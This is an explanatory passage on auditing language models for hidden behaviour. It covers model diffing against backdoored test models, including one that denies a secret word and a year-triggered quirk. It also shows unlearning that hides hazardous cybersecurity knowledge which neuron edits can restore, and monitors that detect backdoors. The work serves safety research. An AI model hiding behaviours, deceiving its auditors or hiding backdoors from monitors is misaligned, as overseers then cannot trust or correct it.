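The test scores appear in 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work. There were 68 test models, each made by adding a small set of trained weights to an existing model. Ten were clean and 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as believing false facts, exploiting flaws in a reward or assuming the user's gender. Some gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and denied it when someone guessed correctly. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5.5, did not know what any model had learned.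 It examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools:

| Auditor's tools | Correct audits (of 174) |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering the model along the direction that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times. An attribution graph for any of those prompts would probably have shown nothing unusual.

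The neuron readings account for 14 of the 35 points gained, and steering accounts for the rest. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that finds such behaviour 75% of the time without false alarms, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 2.7%. That would be far better than the 8.6% calculated earlier for natural language autoencoders. But the two methods were tested on different models, and ten clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely.

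The test models may also have been too easy to audit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on random text, and that simple tools can identify the subject from that shift. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces, because mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not be realistic stand-ins for more broadly trained models. A developer who wanted to hide a backdoor could presumably mix in ordinary data too.

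Other methods train a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features for the activations of two models, and look for features that belong to only one of them. A standard crosscoder tends to use its capacity on what the models share, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for the differences. It found a relevant feature in all ten of its test models, while the best of the other crosscoders found one in six and the rest in four or five. A feature counted only if steering with it and reading the texts that activate it both supported the finding.

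Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, which have no matching neurons. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using crosscoders first to discover differences that nobody had thought to look for, then validating those differences with other methods.

All these comparisons require a suitable earlier model, which outside auditors often don't have. A tendency that the base model already had will not show up as a difference. Broad training changes so much that the list of differences can become too long to read.

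### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It is a useful test case because developers usually judge its success by the model's outputs, and they can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models after unlearning that targeted WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. As 新智元 reports, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

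Comparing neurons with those of the original models showed how the knowledge was hidden. Some methods had in effect installed a backdoor that disrupted the model's internal computation on text about cybersecurity. These included the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test. Four others (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) suppressed the answer close to the output, after the model had apparently computed it. They did this by amplifying neurons that are active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50 and in TAR's case by several hundred.

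Interventions support this account. In several models, returning a few dozen of each model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed the single direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations. This raised the share of questions where the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

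Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. That seems right for the 14 models, but the other nine could have lost the knowledge or hidden it in a way that this test doesn't detect. An earlier experiment by Deeb and Roger (2024) also suggests that unlearning can hide knowledge. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the missing facts and tested them on other missing facts that could not be deduced from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

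Several papers from 2026 fit this pattern:

- *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning in five languages. They stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that. This is weaker evidence than restoring an answer, since a small difference in activations could still remove a particular fact.
- *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) proposes, as a conjecture, that existing methods suppress sensitive outputs while the model's internal representations keep the knowledge.
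- *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) found "forgetting" scores of up to 0.97 for three common methods, but the models had become useless for everything else.

*Causal Routing for Unlearning* trains gates that switch off selected neurons depending on the query. Under adversarial questioning, its models recalled 5% of the material they were meant to forget, compared with 25% for the next-best method. But the base model's weights stay frozen, so anyone who can remove the gates should be able to recover the knowledge.

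An audit of the features active on one hacking question could correctly explain why the model gave a wrong answer, down to the neurons that disrupted its answer. This would not show that the model is unable to answer the question in another format or after a little more training.

### Merging explanations of different inputs

An auditor may have explanations of 1,000 approvals, each correct for its own input. Collecting every part that any of them marks as important can still fail to give a correct overall account of how the model approves code.

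Let $S_1$ be the important parts on input $x_1$ and $S_2$ those on $x_2$. The merged account contains $S_1 \cup S_2$, so on $x_1$ it includes any parts of $S_2$ that the first explanation treated as idle and leaves out the other idle parts. The joint test does not check this mixture, but the any-combination test that Braun and colleagues aim to pass does.

Merging explanations of separate inputs can produce a wrong prediction, as the refusal example shows. On a question about a familiar name, the refusal feature is inactive because it receives a default input of +3 and a "known entity" input of −4. An explanation of the answer can leave out the refusal feature and both inputs, because without them the model still gives the answer a logit of 5 and the start of a refusal a logit of 1. An explanation of a refusal on an unfamiliar name includes the default input and the refusal feature but doesn't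 need the "known entity" feature. If the auditor merges the two explanations and runs the result on the familiar name, the refusal feature receives +3 without the −4 that would offset it. The logit for the start of a refusal rises to 7, so the merged explanation predicts a refusal where the model answers.

The fake explanation with a separate component for each prompt, in effect a lookup table, is an extreme case. Suppose part of the code reviewer multiplies a test score $x$ by 2. Somebody "explains" this with 1,000 components, each of which multiplies $x$ by 2, and a leftover component that multiplies it by −1,998. Together they add up to the true weight:

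$$1000 \times 2 - 1998 = 2$$

On prompt 17, the explanation marks only component 17 as important. Removing the other 1,000 components still gives the correct output, $2x$, so the explanation passes the joint test. But merging the explanations of prompts 17 and 18 gives $4x$, twice the correct value.

Merging components is not fully safe either, because real components pass the any-combination test only approximately. The merged account also grows quickly, and one for just the princess and prince sentences would have 215 components. It would cover only the inputs it was built from, so merging the explanations of a thousand approvals without the secret phrase would still leave out the backdoor.

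### Flagging outputs with an unusual cause

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the auditor gives a detector the model, a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaved normally, and a new input. The detector scores how much the cause of the new output differs from the usual cause.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested an early version on models with a planted quirk: they answered truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. Probes at every layer produced a list $x$ of estimates of whether a statement was true. The researchers fitted a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, to these lists for Alice's easy questions. Their anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

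$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The detector then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen examples of either. This requirement is realistic because auditors may be able to verify only a model's easy answers.

The distance accounts for which values normally occur together. Suppose the estimates at two layers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2, the distance is about 2.1. If one is 2 and the other is −2, it is about 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. A detector can therefore flag some unfamiliar combinations of familiar activity, which a search for new features would miss.

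Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They think the approach may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

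The 2026 detector by Keenan and colleagues compares inputs through the model's parameters instead of its activations. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's behaviour on one example depends on another. In the standard form, and leaving out a sign, the influence of a trusted example $x_i$ on a new input $x$ is

$$I(x_i, x) = \nabla_w L(x)^T \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_w L(x_i)$$

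Each gradient $\nabla_w L$ describes how changing the weights would change the loss on that example, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the trusted examples have little influence on a new output, the output probably relies on weights that normal behaviour doesn't use. Measuring this influence is closer to comparing mechanisms, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* considers necessary for this kind of monitoring. The detector detected both backdoors and adversarial inputs, but it takes a lot of computation because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters.

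A detector for the code reviewer could flag harmless code in a new programming language as well as the secret phrase. A person or another model therefore has to review what it flags, as with the screening of training transcripts.

Whatever the model did on the trusted set counts as normal. A detector would therefore miss a constant feature that makes the reviewer lenient on every change. It would also miss misleading reviews that result from the model's ordinary way of summarising tests.

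### Matching checks to failures

The table also includes paired prompts and any-combination removal, which start from a particular input but test it under changed conditions.

| Check | Failures it can cover | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Global weights | Dormant or suppressed features, if the dictionary has them and filters keep their connections | Training a transcoder, then sorting through millions of connections or more |
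| Comparison with an earlier model | Dormant behaviour and constant features that training added; knowledge that unlearning hid | Access to both models; running an auditor or training a crosscoder |
| Merged explanations | Conclusions that hold for one input but not for related ones | Explaining many inputs and testing idle parts in combination |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Triggers that first appear in deployment; unfamiliar combinations of familiar activity | A trusted set, a calculation for every input and a review of false alarms |
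| Paired prompts | Features whose silence decides the output | A second run, and the work of choosing a good comparison |
| Any-combination removal | Backup parts and cancelling effects that joint removal misses | Many runs per input; training the components |
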